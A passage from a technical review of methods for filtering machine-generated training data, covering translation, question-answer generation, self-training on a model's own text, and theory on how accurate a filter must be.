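The 66% figure and the corresponding German–English and English–Japanese figures therefore come from small models built in 2023. Gritta and colleagues could produce a current figure with little extra work. They already have about 352,000 human-translated pairs, so they could train one student model on those, another on the same number of filtered translations, and a third on the same number of randomly chosen translations.

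## Filtering generated questions and answers

A translation generator always starts from an existing sentence. A question-answering generator may write only the answers to questions that people wrote, as in Zhang and colleagues' SQuAD experiment, or it may write both the questions and the answers from a passage. The second approach can produce almost unlimited question–answer pairs because any passage can yield new ones, but the questions can be flawed as well as the answers.

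A passage might say that Boston played the Pittsburgh Pirates in the first modern World Series in 1903. If a person asks which team Boston played and the generator marks "Boston" as the answer, that span is wrong. The question is still good, so correcting the answer would fix the example.

A generator that also writes the question can produce one that this passage doesn't answer, such as who won the series. It can also pair a good question with the wrong answer, such as "Which team did Boston play?" with "1903". Other questions are too easy, such as "In what year did Boston play in the first modern World Series?", which a student can answer by matching words. A filter that only checks for errors will keep this last question and its answer because they are correct, though they teach little.

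### Likelihood under the generator

The filter that needs the least compute uses the generator's own probabilities. In *End-to-End Synthetic Data Generation for Domain Adaptation of Question Answering Systems*, Shakeri, dos Santos and colleagues (2020) trained BART, a pretrained language model, to write a question about a passage and then answer it in a second pass. They scored each pair by the total log-probability of the answer's tokens. They left out the question's probability because questions are usually longer than answers and would dominate the score.

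They sampled ten question-answer pairs for each of 100,000 passages, removed those whose answer did not occur in the passage, and kept the five highest-scoring pairs per passage. They then trained BERT on the remaining pairs and tested it on Natural Questions, a set of Google queries with answers from Wikipedia.

| Training data | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pairs per passage, unfiltered | 47.12 | 62.61 |
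| Best five of ten by likelihood | 52.64 | 65.56 |
| Pairs that passed a round-trip check | 53.11 | 66.45 |
| Five pairs per passage, unfiltered | 52.20 | 66.19 |
| Best five of twenty by likelihood | 51.08 | 63.50 |
| Human questions and answers | 66.50 | 78.55 |

Compared with the first row, the likelihood filter recovered 28% of the loss in exact match. But the fourth row, from the paper's comparison of sampling methods, is in effect a random-subset control. Five unselected pairs per passage did almost as well as the best five of ten on exact match, and slightly better on F1. Nearly all of the apparent gain therefore came from using fewer pairs, though it is unclear why ten pairs per passage did so badly.

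Keeping only the best five of twenty generated question-answer pairs gave worse results than not filtering. Shakeri and colleagues suspect that the top-ranked pairs were too similar to each other. On a set of biomedical questions, the filter made almost no difference (46.88 exact match without it and 46.74 with it).

### Round-trip consistency

A round-trip filter checks each question-answer pair with a question-answering model. *Synthetic QA Corpora Generation with Roundtrip Consistency* (Alberti, Andor and colleagues, 2019) introduced the method and illustrates it with a passage about the World Series. One model picks a likely answer from the passage, such as "1903". Another writes a question to fit it, "when did the red sox first go to the world series". A third model is given the passage and the question, but not the chosen answer, and marks its own answer. If it also marks "1903", the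 pair goes into the training set.

Alberti and colleagues applied this filter to question-answer pairs generated from 8 million stretches of Wikipedia text, using one set of models trained on SQuAD and another trained on Natural Questions. About 30% of the pairs passed with the SQuAD models and 40% with the Natural Questions models. Students trained on filtered pairs and then on real SQuAD questions did better than students whose generated pairs were unfiltered.

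They also checked a small sample by hand and found that 39% of the 46 pairs that passed the filter were correct, compared with 16% of the 44 that failed. If these rates hold for the whole pool, the filter discarded between 38% and 49% of all correct pairs, and most of the pairs it kept were wrong.

The answering model may disagree with the intended answer because the pair is wrong or because the question is too hard for the model. The filter treats both cases the same, so it loses good pairs. For example, a model that doesn't connect Boston with the Red Sox may fail the question above, and the filter would then remove a good pair.

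Suppose a pool contains 500 easy correct pairs, 300 hard correct pairs and 200 wrong ones, and the answering model returns the intended answer for 95%, 40% and 10% of them. A filter that keeps only the pairs where the answers match will keep 475 easy, 120 hard and 20 wrong pairs. Accuracy rises from 80% to 97%, but the filter discards as many hard correct pairs as wrong ones (180 of each). If the student is about as capable as the answering model, it could already answer most of the questions that remain. *Improved Synthetic Training for Reading Comprehension* (2020) therefore recommends checking the pairs with a different model from the student, preferably a stronger one.

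### Generating more questions than needed

Puri, Spring and colleagues (2020), in *Training Question Answering Models From Synthetic Data*, measured how much the discarded questions matter. They split SQuAD's training documents in half, trained their generators and filter on one half, and generated questions about the other. They used two students, the public BERT-Large and a 345-million-parameter BERT they had pretrained themselves. Scores are exact match, averaged over five random splits.

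| Training data | Pairs | Own BERT | BERT-Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated questions, human answers | 42,472 | 83.4 | 79.0 |
| The same, round-trip filter | 24,310 | 84.0 | 76.5 |
| The same, two questions per answer, then filter | 47,772 | 85.6 | 81.7 |
| Generated questions and answers | 229,297 | 79.1 | 78.2 |
| The same, round-trip filter | 93,866 | 86.3 | 84.1 |
| The same, two questions per answer, then filter | 184,992 | 87.1 | 85.2 |
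| Human questions and answers | 42,472 | 86.3 | 82.4 |

When the generator also chose the answers, the filter raised the first student's score by 7.2 points, matching the score from human data. By the usual formula, the filter recovered 100% of the loss. But the filtered set was more than twice as large as the human one, and the experiment had no random-subset control.

When people had chosen the answers, the unfiltered data was much better and the filter added only 0.6 points. The filter made BERT-Large 2.5 points worse. Puri and colleagues attribute this to the filter discarding good pairs, which hurts BERT-Large more because its pretraining was weaker and it needs more examples.

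One remedy is to generate two questions for each answer, check each question separately and keep any that pass, so an answer is lost only if both of its questions fail. This beat the plain filter in every comparison, although it also roughly doubled the amount of data.

They used the same method to produce 19.9 million pairs from Wikipedia articles outside SQuAD. Their BERT scored 88.4 after training on these, compared with 87.7 after training on all 87,599 human pairs in SQuAD. But the generators and the filter had also learned from those human pairs, so the result doesn't show that a developer could do without them.

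A larger answering model also made a better filter. With a 1.2-billion-parameter filter, 184,992 pairs passed and the student scored 87.1, compared with 144,322 pairs and a score of 85.9 with a 345-million-parameter filter. Puri and colleagues think the larger model answers more of the good questions correctly.

### Agreement among several models

A single answering model can get a good question wrong by chance. In *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation*, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) trained six answering models that differed only in their random starting point, and kept a question-answer pair if all six returned the intended answer. They trained their question generator partly on AdversarialQA, a set of questions that people wrote to fool existing models, so many of the generated questions were meant to be hard.

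The table gives exact-match scores for students trained only on the generated pairs. The last column is for questions that RoBERTa, the same kind of model as the students, had answered incorrectly.

| Filter | Pairs kept | SQuAD | Hardest questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 566,730 | 68.2 | 25.2 |
| Confidence of the question generator | 566,725 | 69.3 | 26.2 |
| Confidence of the model that chose the answer | 362,281 | 68.4 | 28.0 |
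| Estimated effect on validation error | 288,636 | 68.1 | 27.4 |
| Agreement of all six models | 250,188 | 74.2 | 31.9 |
| Relabelling by the six models | 528,694 | 74.8 | 35.2 |
| Relabelling plus answer confidence | 380,785 | 75.1 | 36.0 |
| Human data | 117,599 | 74.2 | 43.4 |

Filtering by agreement worked far better than filtering by the question generator's confidence. The best confidence threshold removed only five pairs, so the one-point difference between the first two rows is mostly noise. This noise also makes the gains of up to three points in the next two rows hard to interpret.

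Relabelling worked even better. If at least five of the six models returned the intended answer, Bartolo and colleagues kept the pair. Otherwise, if at least two models agreed on another answer, they replaced the intended answer with that one. They discarded a pair only when no two models agreed. Relabelling kept 93% of the questions, compared with 44% for six-model agreement, and its advantage was largest on the hardest questions. Their best method first removed answers that the answer-choosing model had little confidence in, then relabelled the rest.

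On the hardest questions, that combination recovered 59% of the loss, compared with 37% for agreement alone. On SQuAD, both recovered all of it. The real dataset was again much smaller than the generated ones, so these percentages overstate what would be achieved with only as many generated pairs as real ones.

Agreement among models can be useful because they make different mistakes, but a second model does not always score examples better than the model that generated them. Kulshreshtha, Belfer and colleagues (2021), in *Back-Training excels Self-Training at Unsupervised Domain Adaptation of Question Generation*, compared the two ways of scoring on machine learning texts. They used one model to write questions about passages and another to retrieve the passage that answers a question. Either the model that produced a question-passage pair or the other model scored it, and the filter kept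 the best 75%.

Filtering made little difference. The best question generator scored 18.48 BLEU without a filter, 18.62 with filtering by the model that generated the pairs, and 18.67 with filtering by the other model. For retrieval, the correct passage was among the top 20 in 77.73%, 77.40% and 78.86% of cases, respectively. By comparison, training the question generator on human questions with retrieved passages, instead of generated questions with human passages, had raised its BLEU score from 9.43 to 18.48. Kulshreshtha and colleagues suspect the data was already too good for a filter to help much, though filtering did cut the training data by a quarter without harm.

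### Estimating what a question is worth

All of these filters ask whether a pair is likely to be correct. Yue, Yao and Sun (2022), in *Synthetic Question Value Estimation for Domain Adaptation of Question Answering*, trained a model to predict how much a pair would improve the student. The developer needs some real examples from the subject of interest, 1,000 in their main experiment. Training then repeats the following steps 2,000 times:

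1. The value estimator reads 80 generated pairs and gives each a value between 0 and 1.
2. The program selects each pair with a probability equal to its value.
3. A question-answering model trains briefly on the selected pairs.
4. The change in its exact match on the real examples becomes the estimator's reward. If the score rose, the estimator learns to make similar selections more likely.
5. The question-answering model returns to its original state.

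Yue and colleagues then kept the 60% of pairs with the highest values. They compared this with a likelihood filter that also kept 60%, and with a round-trip filter. The generators wrote only the questions, for answers already marked in the passages. These are the F1 scores:

| Test set | No filter | Round-trip | Likelihood | Value estimator | Human questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsQA | 60.7 | 60.8 | 61.2 | 61.6 | 64.6 |
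| Natural Questions | 72.6 | 71.2 | 72.1 | 73.2 | 78.1 |
| HotpotQA | 70.0 | 70.5 | 70.5 | 71.7 | 73.9 |
| TriviaQA | 63.9 | 64.4 | 61.7 | 68.5 | 70.3 |

The value estimator was the best filter on all four test sets and recovered between 11% and 72% of the loss. The comparison is fairer than most, because the unfiltered set had about as many pairs as the human one, and the likelihood filter kept the same number as the estimator. The round-trip filter raised scores by at most half a point and lowered the Natural Questions score by 1.4 points. This fits Puri and colleagues' result that the filter does little when the answers are already good.

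Three people also labelled 200 of the generated questions. The round-trip filter kept 60% of the questions that fitted their answers, but only 47.5% of those that were also non-trivial. The likelihood filter kept 65% and 52%, and the value estimator kept 70% and 59%. For example, both older filters kept "Who is the founder of CNN", but the estimator rejected it.

However, choosing 60% of the pairs at random would also keep about 60% of the good non-trivial questions. The estimator's main advantage on these questions is therefore that, unlike the likelihood filter, it doesn't discard them more often than chance.

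### Answers from current language models

Current generators usually write a worked solution instead of marking a span. For existing questions, filtering those solutions seems to help little. *OpenThoughts* (2025) generated 63,200 answers to questions in each of several subjects, applied different filters and trained on 31,600 of the remaining examples. For mathematics, choosing examples at random beat every filter. A text classifier worked best for code, and keeping the longest answers worked best for science, but training on all the answers did about as well as the best of these methods in every subject. The researchers decided not to filter answers.

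*OpenMMReasoner* (2025) reports a similar decision to keep all 583,000 examples in a dataset of questions about images. Filtering by difficulty or by length made the student worse, which the researchers attribute to a loss of variety in the answers.

When the model writes the questions too, developers still use versions of the round-trip check. In *CoT-Self-Instruct*, Yu, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) had a model use reasoning to write a new problem along with its answer. The model then solved the problem several times from the question alone, and they discarded the problem if the most common answer differed from the original. The original answer has an advantage because the model found it while constructing the problem. Yu and colleagues report that this filter worked better than only requiring the later solutions to agree with each other. They accept that it also removes correct problems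 that are too difficult.

*MindLoom* (2026) describes a looser rule that keeps a question if a judge accepts at least one of three sampled solutions. This rule keeps many hard questions but drops those where the judge rejects all three solutions, because the student would have no reliable answer to learn from.

*ZenGen* (2026) filters questions about stories. When every tested model fails a question, a stronger model checks whether it has a consistent answer in the story. If it does, the question counts as hard rather than bad. The pipeline also tests models with the story, the question or the answer options removed in turn. A model that still answers correctly without the story is using a shortcut, so this test can catch some of the trivial pairs that a round-trip filter keeps.

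Round-trip checks can discard most of the correct examples when answers are long. In *FALCON* (2026), generators wrote questions with matching database queries, and people who checked 181 examples found 84% of them correct. One round-trip filter had a 70-billion-parameter model try three times to reproduce the query from the question. A trained quality model kept 93% of the correct examples and cut the share of wrong ones from 16% to 4%. The paper reports that it kept eight to nine times as many correct examples as the competing filters, which implies that they kept only about 10% to 12%.

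### Whether stronger generators need less filtering

*Provenance-Grounded Gating and Adaptive Recovery in Synthetic Post-Training Data Curation* (Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen3 generators of three sizes. The generators wrote questions and answers from 1,500 passages of commercial contracts, biomedical abstracts and Wikipedia articles. One filter checked each claim in an answer against the source passage. Another scored general quality without seeing the passage, and a question-answer pair had to pass both. The student, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, was scored by ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that an answer shares, in order, with a reference.

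| Generator | Unfiltered | Filtered | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 0.5227 | 0.5388 | 0.0161 |
| 4 billion | 0.5577 | 0.5606 | 0.0029 |
| 8 billion | 0.5734 | 0.5764 | 0.0030 |

Switching from the smallest generator to the middle one, without any filter, helped about twice as much as filtering the smallest one's output. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that filtering matters less as generators improve, but they warn that differences of this size may be noise. For the largest generator, the quality filter alone lowered the score to 0.5667, a drop larger than the gain from both filters.

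*CuratorKIT* (2026) presents the same results more favourably, noting that filtering improved all three metrics for all three generators. Because the three metrics score the same outputs, these nine gains are closer to three independent results than to nine.

The gains were small even though the filters removed many pairs. With one of the judges, they rejected about 42% of the pairs from every generator. The researchers had deliberately corrupted about 20% of the examples, and the filters caught 42% to 89% of these in the largest generator's data, depending on the type of fault, compared with 17% to 27% in the smallest one's. Yet removing them from the largest generator's data barely changed the student's performance.

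One explanation is that the student already knew how to answer such questions, and about 3,000 training examples mostly taught it the expected style. Another is that ROUGE-L hardly changes when an otherwise well-worded answer contains a wrong date. The test references were also generated, and no student was trained on human data, so the share of the loss recovered is unknown.

Repairing rejected pairs did not clearly help the student either. Bhattacharjee and colleagues regenerated them with different settings or instructions, which increased the number of accepted pairs by 42%. But with the largest generator, the student's score fell to 0.5585.

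A stronger generator should make fewer mistakes on the same questions, and the older results suggest that filters help less when the data is better. But developers often use stronger generators to write harder questions, where mistakes are more common. Bartolo and colleagues noticed that when their generator tried to write complex questions, they often didn't match their answers. In *Domain-Adaptation through Synthetic Data* (2026), a language model reviewer still rejected a quarter of 31,777 question-answer pairs on German law, spanning four levels of difficulty, as unanswerable, unsupported by the statute or redundant.

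Removing such pairs may not help. Havrilla and colleagues found that their harder problems helped the student model despite containing more errors, and they suggest that fine-tuning may tolerate a good deal of invalid reasoning in the data.

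## Filtering when a model is retrained on its own text

Free text has no standard to check it against, whereas a translation can be checked against its source sentence and an answer against its question. If a model writes an encyclopedia article about a village church, thousands of different articles would be acceptable. A filter can check whether the text is fluent, predictable or similar to human writing, but an article with an invented architect can pass all three checks.

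Researchers evaluate the student with benchmark questions or by its perplexity on human text. This perplexity is easy to confuse with the generator's perplexity on its own text, which a filter can use as a confidence score.

Errors can also accumulate over repeated rounds of training, and if each new generator scores its own text, the filter changes every round. *Why Self-Distillation Helps and Hurts* (Wu, Yang and Sun) shows that in linear regression, repeatedly training a model on its own labels removes noise but also gradually removes real signal.

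A short calculation shows what a filter changes. Suppose a model with parameters $\theta$ samples texts $x$ freely from its own distribution $p_\theta$ and then takes one training step on them. The average direction of that step is

$$\sum_x p_\theta(x)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x) = \sum_x \nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(x) = \nabla_\theta \sum_x p_\theta(x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

When a model is retrained on its own unfiltered text, some texts push a parameter up and others push it down. These changes cancel on average but not exactly in a finite sample, so the model drifts at random. Filtering moves the model in a consistent direction, since a model trained only on its low-perplexity texts, for example, learns to write more like them. Whether this improves the model depends on whether the filter's score tracks a quality worth having.

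### A billion tokens per round

In *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) investigated why some researchers report that models improve when trained on their own text while others report collapse. The reports of collapse mostly came from very small models, so the team tested the 7 and 13 billion parameter versions of OLMo-2, a family of open language models whose original training data is public.

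In each round, the model generated a billion tokens and then trained on them. It generated each text either with no prompt or from the first 3 or 64 tokens of a document in its original training data. After three rounds without a filter, the 7B model's average on six benchmarks fell from 59.9 to between 58.4 and 59.0, depending on the prompt length, and the 13B model's fell from 65.3 to between 63.1 and 63.6.

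To test filtering, Nakamura and colleagues had the 7B model write three billion tokens without an opening to continue, then compute the perplexity of each text. They trained separate students on the low-, middle- and high-perplexity texts for one round.

| Text used for further training | Benchmark average | Perplexity on the original corpus |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 59.9 | 11.04 |
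| Unfiltered | 59.5 | 11.34 |
| Low perplexity | 59.8 | 11.43 |
| Middle perplexity | 59.9 | 11.37 |
| High perplexity | 59.5 | 11.40 |

Every student trained on a billion tokens, so the one trained on unfiltered text serves as a random-subset control. Two of the three filters returned the benchmark average to about its starting level, but none raised it above that. All three made perplexity on the original corpus slightly worse than using no filter. Methods such as ToEdit and FORTIFAI's truncated loss reduce the influence of confident text, but selecting the least confident text brought no benefit in this experiment.

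The benchmark differences may also be noise. In a separate comparison, Nakamura and colleagues report 59.7 for what appears to be the same unfiltered setting, so a second run could halve the best filter's 0.4-point gain.

That comparison used other students, trained with the same settings on a billion tokens of real text, to test whether the training procedure was at fault, for example because of a high learning rate. The paper's labels for these results are unreliable. Its text describes only a control trained on Dolmino-Mix, the corpus for OLMo-2's second training stage, but its 7B results include an average of 60.6 labelled Dolmino-Mix and one of 66.3 labelled OLMo-Mix, the first-stage corpus. A gain of over 6 points from more of the same first-stage text would be odd, so the labels may be swapped, but the 13B results don't settle whether they are.

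Real text was better than generated text under either reading. For the 13B model, the two real corpora gave 65.3 and 65.1, compared with 64.5 for generated text, although neither real corpus improved on the starting model. For the 7B model, the share of the loss recovered is almost meaningless because the middle-perplexity filter recovered 36% if the real-data score is 60.6 but only 6% if it is 66.3, and noise adds further uncertainty.

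### Variety and quality of the generated text

Since the perplexity filter didn't help, Nakamura and colleagues looked for other causes. They first measured variety by turning each text into a vector and subtracting the average similarity between pairs of texts from 1. They found no consistent relationship between this score and the benchmark results. In the first round, for instance, the 7B model's texts were less varied with 64-token openings than without them (0.225 against 0.234), but the student trained on the texts with openings did slightly better.

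They conclude that lack of variety is unlikely to be the main cause. Their own figures make this less certain, because within every setting both variety and benchmark results fell from each round to the next. Average similarity mostly reflects the range of subjects in the texts, so it could also miss the loss of rare words. The low-perplexity texts were the most varied of the three groups (0.246) and the high-perplexity texts the least (0.214), the opposite of what one would expect from a filter that favours common phrasing.

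The quality comparison gave a clearer result. GPT-4o compared pairs of texts, one generated and one from the original corpus, and chose the one it judged to be better training data. It chose the 7B model's unprompted texts in 11% of pairs in the first round, 6% in the second and 1.4% in the third. When the model was given 64-token openings to continue, the share fell more slowly, from 19% to 13%.

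Nakamura and colleagues therefore see low quality as a major cause of the loss, but they did not run this comparison on the three perplexity groups. The filter may have failed because perplexity doesn't pick out the better texts, which a better score could fix. Or it may have failed because even the best third of the texts was much worse than human writing, which only a better generator or more real data could fix.

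### Resampling a mixed corpus with a detector

The detector that Drayson and colleagues used to find human text in a mixed pool gives each passage $i$ a probability $q_i$ of being machine-generated. The chance of drawing that passage for training is proportional to

$$(1-q_i)^b, \qquad b \approx 7.5$$

The large exponent is meant to correct the detector's tendency to classify too many passages as machine-generated. It also makes the method nearly as strict as a threshold. A passage with $q = 0.1$ is about 82 times as likely to be drawn as one with $q = 0.5$, because $(0.9/0.5)^{7.5} \approx 82$. The same passage can be drawn up to ten times.

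The detector had 150 million parameters and was trained on the output of 27 language models. When tested on subjects and GPT-4 text that were not in its training data, it gave a random machine-generated passage a higher $q$ than a random human-written one 94% of the time.

Drayson and colleagues trained two models, GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, and SmolLM2, with 360 million. In each of nine rounds, the latest model continued 256-token openings from Wikipedia. The researchers then trained a fresh copy of the original pretrained model, so errors could pass between rounds only through the data. The table shows perplexity on human-written Wikipedia text. The last two columns are for a pool in which a third of the passages were human-written.

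| Student and sampling method | Before the rounds | Generated text only | Mixed pool | Mixed pool, resampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, all words | 29.29 | 58.64 | 31.82 | 29.74 |
| GPT-2, 50 likeliest words | 29.31 | 48.36 | 31.33 | 29.47 |
| SmolLM2, temperature 0.9 | 13.36 | 23.70 | 13.95 | 13.62 |
| SmolLM2, 50 likeliest words | 13.36 | 19.01 | 14.00 | 13.51 |

Most of the improvement came from adding human text. When GPT-2 sampled from all words, adding human text lowered the final perplexity by 26.8 points, and resampling lowered it by another 2.1. Part of that further drop also came from human text, since the detector raises the share of human passages.

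When half of the pool was human, students trained on the resampled data did better than students trained only on the human passages. Drayson and colleagues take this as evidence that well-chosen generated text is valuable. But they drew one and a half times as many passages as the pool contained, three times as many as the human-only students received. All students went through their data once, so the extra training could explain the advantage. A fair control would train students on the human passages for three passes.

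The reported exception is GPT-2 sampling from all words, where resampling made the model's text less varied. Its score on a measure that falls when phrases repeat dropped from 97.5 to 96.5. This drop doesn't show that the filter did harm, because human text scored only 88.8 and the unfiltered model's high score came from increasingly incoherent writing. Resampling also raised the text's score on MAUVE, which measures how closely a collection of texts resembles human writing on a scale up to 100, from 76.0 to 88.5.

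SmolLM2 also had exceptions at a temperature of 0.9, where resampling improved perplexity in all three mixtures tested but lowered MAUVE by 10% to 13% in two of them.

### Radiology reports with a quarter of the data kept real

Hospitals now use language models to draft medical records, which may later become training data. He, Xiang and colleagues (2026) simulated this with chest X-ray reports in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*. In their largest text experiment, masses, nodules and fractures had disappeared from a sample of the generated reports by the fourth round. Pneumonia and other common findings remained.

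They tested remedies on a smaller scale. GPT-2 first trained on 5,000 real reports, then went through four rounds, starting from the pretrained model each time. Its perplexity on real reports was about 5.4 before the rounds and had risen as follows after them:

| Training data in each round | Perplexity on real reports |
|---|---|
| 5,000 generated reports | 211.5 |
| Generated reports, increasing to 25,000 | 346.6 |
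| 25% real, 75% generated | 8.19 |
| The same proportions, filtered | 8.09 |
| 50% real | 6.81 |
| 75% real | 6.21 |

Without real data, the final model's perplexity on its own reports was 1.08, or a probability of about 93% per token. A confidence filter using this model would have accepted almost everything it wrote, even though the model could hardly predict a real report.

The researchers used a separate model, GPT-2 Large, to turn each report into a vector for filtering, because the original generator's assessments of text from its own retrained versions would have been biased. The filter kept the 75% of generated reports that were closest to their ten nearest real neighbours. Among the real reports, it favoured the half that were least like the others, to preserve unusual cases.

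Adding 25% real data lowered perplexity from 211.5 to 8.19, and adding the filter lowered it to 8.09. The last two figures have standard deviations of about 5, so the filter had no measurable effect. Raising the real share to 50% had almost 14 times as large an effect as the filter.

The filter did better on vocabulary. The model used 93 different words with it and 43 without it, and the density of medical terms was 65% of its original level instead of 49%. But the original vocabulary contained thousands of words, and the model trained only on generated reports used 62. Adding real data without a filter therefore lowered the count from 62 to 43, which is odd, so vocabulary counts this small are probably an unreliable measure.

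Even if the gain in vocabulary is real, it may not come from filtering the generated reports. The filter also selected unusual real reports, which would add rare words by themselves. Separating the two effects would require training one student on filtered generated reports and randomly chosen real ones, and another on randomly chosen generated reports and filtered real ones.

Filtering helped more with generated X-ray images. Removing the worst quarter of them improved a standard measure of image quality by 40% with the same 25% share of real images. This was close to the result with 50% real images and no filter.

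Mixing in real data can help a lot, even without a filter. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) describes a 300-million-parameter model with a loss of 3.71 on held-out text. Two new models of the same size were then trained on equal numbers of tokens. The one trained only on text from the first model had a higher loss, 4.07, while the one trained on half real and half generated tokens had a loss of 3.44. The real half was a small corpus repeated 16 times.

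### Whether improvement has to come from outside

Nakamura and colleagues argue that collapse is inherent to naive self-training, and that reported self-improvement probably comes from pipelines in which people have built in "external intelligence", such as carefully written prompts and quality checks. Their results support the first claim for OLMo-2, but the second is an inference because they did not test such a pipeline.

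A model can improve when retrained on its own unfiltered text. In *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From*, Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on 5 million tokens that it had generated from only a start marker. The model got better at reasoning, mathematics and code, although its largest gain on school mathematics soon faded. Human text from a public corpus did not produce the same gains. The same procedure with LLaMA-3.2-1B's own text gave that model only small gains on multiple-choice tests and made it clearly worse at code.

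They suggest that this training brings out abilities a model already has but doesn't fully use. They also used a learning rate one-sixtieth of the peak rate for OLMo-2 7B and far less text, so the model had less opportunity to drift. Naive self-training therefore doesn't always cause collapse, though the gains depend heavily on the model.

The same experiments help explain why filtering by perplexity did so little. Alemohammad and colleagues compared text from Qwen2.5-0.5B with text from LLaMA-3.2-1B. Qwen's average loss per token was almost the same on both, at 9.10 for its own text and 9.01 for LLaMA's, but only its own text improved its reasoning. A filter based only on average perplexity can't distinguish the two.

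A more direct test of outside knowledge is Sick, Hoyer and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Training*. They gave Gemma 4 E2B, a small Google model, only the names of topics, such as "Abstract Algebra". The model wrote its own questions, explanations and answers, and then filtered them in two steps:

1. It ran a round-trip check on each question and on a paraphrase of it, and kept the question only if both answers matched the original.
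2. The student answered the remaining questions several times. Any that it always answered as intended were removed as too easy.

During training, a slowly updated copy of the model received the question, explanation and answer. The model itself received only the question and learned to match the copy's word probabilities. Its score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects, rose from 37.5 to 42.7 without filters, to 45.4 with the first filter and to 47.7 with both. The filters accounted for about half of the gain with both filters, which required no human answers or stronger model.

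How much the filters helped depended on this training method. Ordinary fine-tuning on the generated answers gave 38.8 without filters and 38.3 in the main comparison, which apparently used the filtered questions. It is unclear how much of the filters' benefit came from removing wrong answers. When Sick and colleagues turned off the filters and deliberately made 75% of the answers wrong, their method lost only 1.9 points, less than the 2.7 that the first filter added. That filter may have helped mainly by removing ambiguous questions. They did not run a control with the same number of randomly chosen questions.

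The model probably learned few new facts. It already scored 69.9 on MMLU when allowed to reason before answering, and training raised this by only 1.2 points. Most of the gain without reasoning therefore looks like better access to facts it had already learned. Sick and colleagues say that their method can only amplify existing knowledge. On school mathematics, though, the score with reasoning rose from 72.7 to 80.9, so training also helped when the model reasoned first.

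These results contradict Nakamura and colleagues' claim if "external intelligence" means facts or correct answers from outside. They are consistent with it if the term includes topic names, prompts and filter design, all of which people supplied. But under that broader definition, the claim covers almost any procedure that someone has designed and gives little indication of what a filter must contain. *Escaping Collapse* (Babakniya, 2025) studies the more useful question of how much curation a model needs to keep improving through repeated training.

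Outside information isn't always enough either. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* reports experiments in which the copy of the model could see extra information, such as the solution to a mathematics problem. This training reduced accuracy on competition mathematics by up to 17% in relative terms across five models trained to reason at length.

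## How accurate a filter has to be

Most filters keep some wrong examples and discard some correct ones. *Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024) calculates how many such mistakes a student model can tolerate if generated data is unlimited. The limit is high, but it depends on assumptions that rarely hold for translation or question answering.

### The breakdown point

Suppose a generator labels real emails as spam or not spam and gets a share $p$ of them wrong. A filter keeps each correctly labelled email with probability $\phi$ and each wrongly labelled one with probability $\psi$. Feng and colleagues proved that, with enough data, the student becomes as accurate as any classifier can be if

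$$p < \frac{1}{1+\psi/\phi}$$

If $p$ is above this limit, the student learns the opposite of the truth and gets every email wrong.

The condition amounts to requiring that correct examples outnumber wrong ones after filtering. Of all the generated examples, a share $\phi(1-p)$ is correct and passes the filter, and a share $\psi p$ is wrong and passes. Then

$$\phi(1-p) > \psi p \iff \phi > p(\phi+\psi) \iff p < \frac{\phi}{\phi+\psi} = \frac{1}{1+\psi/\phi}$$

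With $\phi = 0.9$ and $\psi = 0.3$, the limit is $1/(1+1/3) = 0.75$. For 1,000 emails, a generator just below the limit and one just above it give:

| Wrong labels before filtering | Correct emails kept | Wrong emails kept | Correct share after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 270 | 210 | 56% |
| 80% | 180 | 240 | 43% |

The limit is 0.5 without a filter, when $\phi$ and $\psi$ are both 1, and rises to 1 with a perfect filter, when $\psi$ is 0. A filter that keeps 9% of correct examples and 3% of wrong ones has the same limit as one that keeps 90% and 30%, because the discarded examples can be replaced when data is unlimited. A stricter threshold therefore helps only if it removes wrong examples at a higher rate than correct ones.

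The same ratio, $\psi/\phi$, appears in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), which covers only whether a filter helps at all. In its simple model, a student answers each question using similar training examples, and filtering brings the student closer to the truth only if $\psi/\phi$ is below 1. A filter that removes 99% of the data may discard nearly all the correct examples similar to some question, which makes the ratio large for that question.

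### Patterned errors, limited data and long text

The proof assumes two equally common classes, a linear student, and real inputs that form two clusters in a high-dimensional space. It also assumes that the filter judges each example independently.

With two classes, any generator more accurate than a coin toss already meets the theorem's condition, so the theorem, taken literally, makes filtering its output unnecessary. In practice, though, unfiltered data often does harm, partly because generators' errors follow patterns. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, object that treating generated data as real inputs with noisy labels ignores how a generator's outputs depend on its inputs.

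Correct examples effectively have to outnumber wrong ones for each kind of input, not just overall. For example, a generator might label 90% of emails correctly but mark every newsletter, the other 10%, as spam. Its overall error rate is far below 50%, but a flexible student model will still learn that newsletters are spam.

With limited data, accuracy changes gradually instead of jumping from 0% to 100%. El Firdoussi, Seddik and colleagues showed this in *Maximizing the Potential of Synthetic Data* (2024) for a similar classifier whose training set is only a fixed multiple of the number of input features. Its accuracy depends partly on the margin $\phi(1-p) - \psi p$. Accuracy also suffers when the generator produces the inputs as well as the labels and those inputs differ from real ones.

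A thin margin requires a lot of data. In the table's first row, correct emails lead by 60 out of 480, a margin of one eighth. Chance fluctuations shrink only with the square root of the amount of data, so the student needs roughly $8^2 = 64$ times as many emails as it would with perfect labels.

Summaries and translations are rarely just right or wrong, so Feng and colleagues use a similarity score between 0 and 1 instead of correctness. A summary that scores 0.4 counts as 40% correct. The condition then requires the kept examples to score above 0.5 on average, but that number has no special meaning for text. In their news experiment, even a strong summariser averaged only 34.5 out of 100 on ROUGE-1, which measures how many single words a summary shares with a human one. For long text, the breakdown point is useful for comparing filters but not for deciding whether a filter is accurate enough.

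### Matrix eigenvalues

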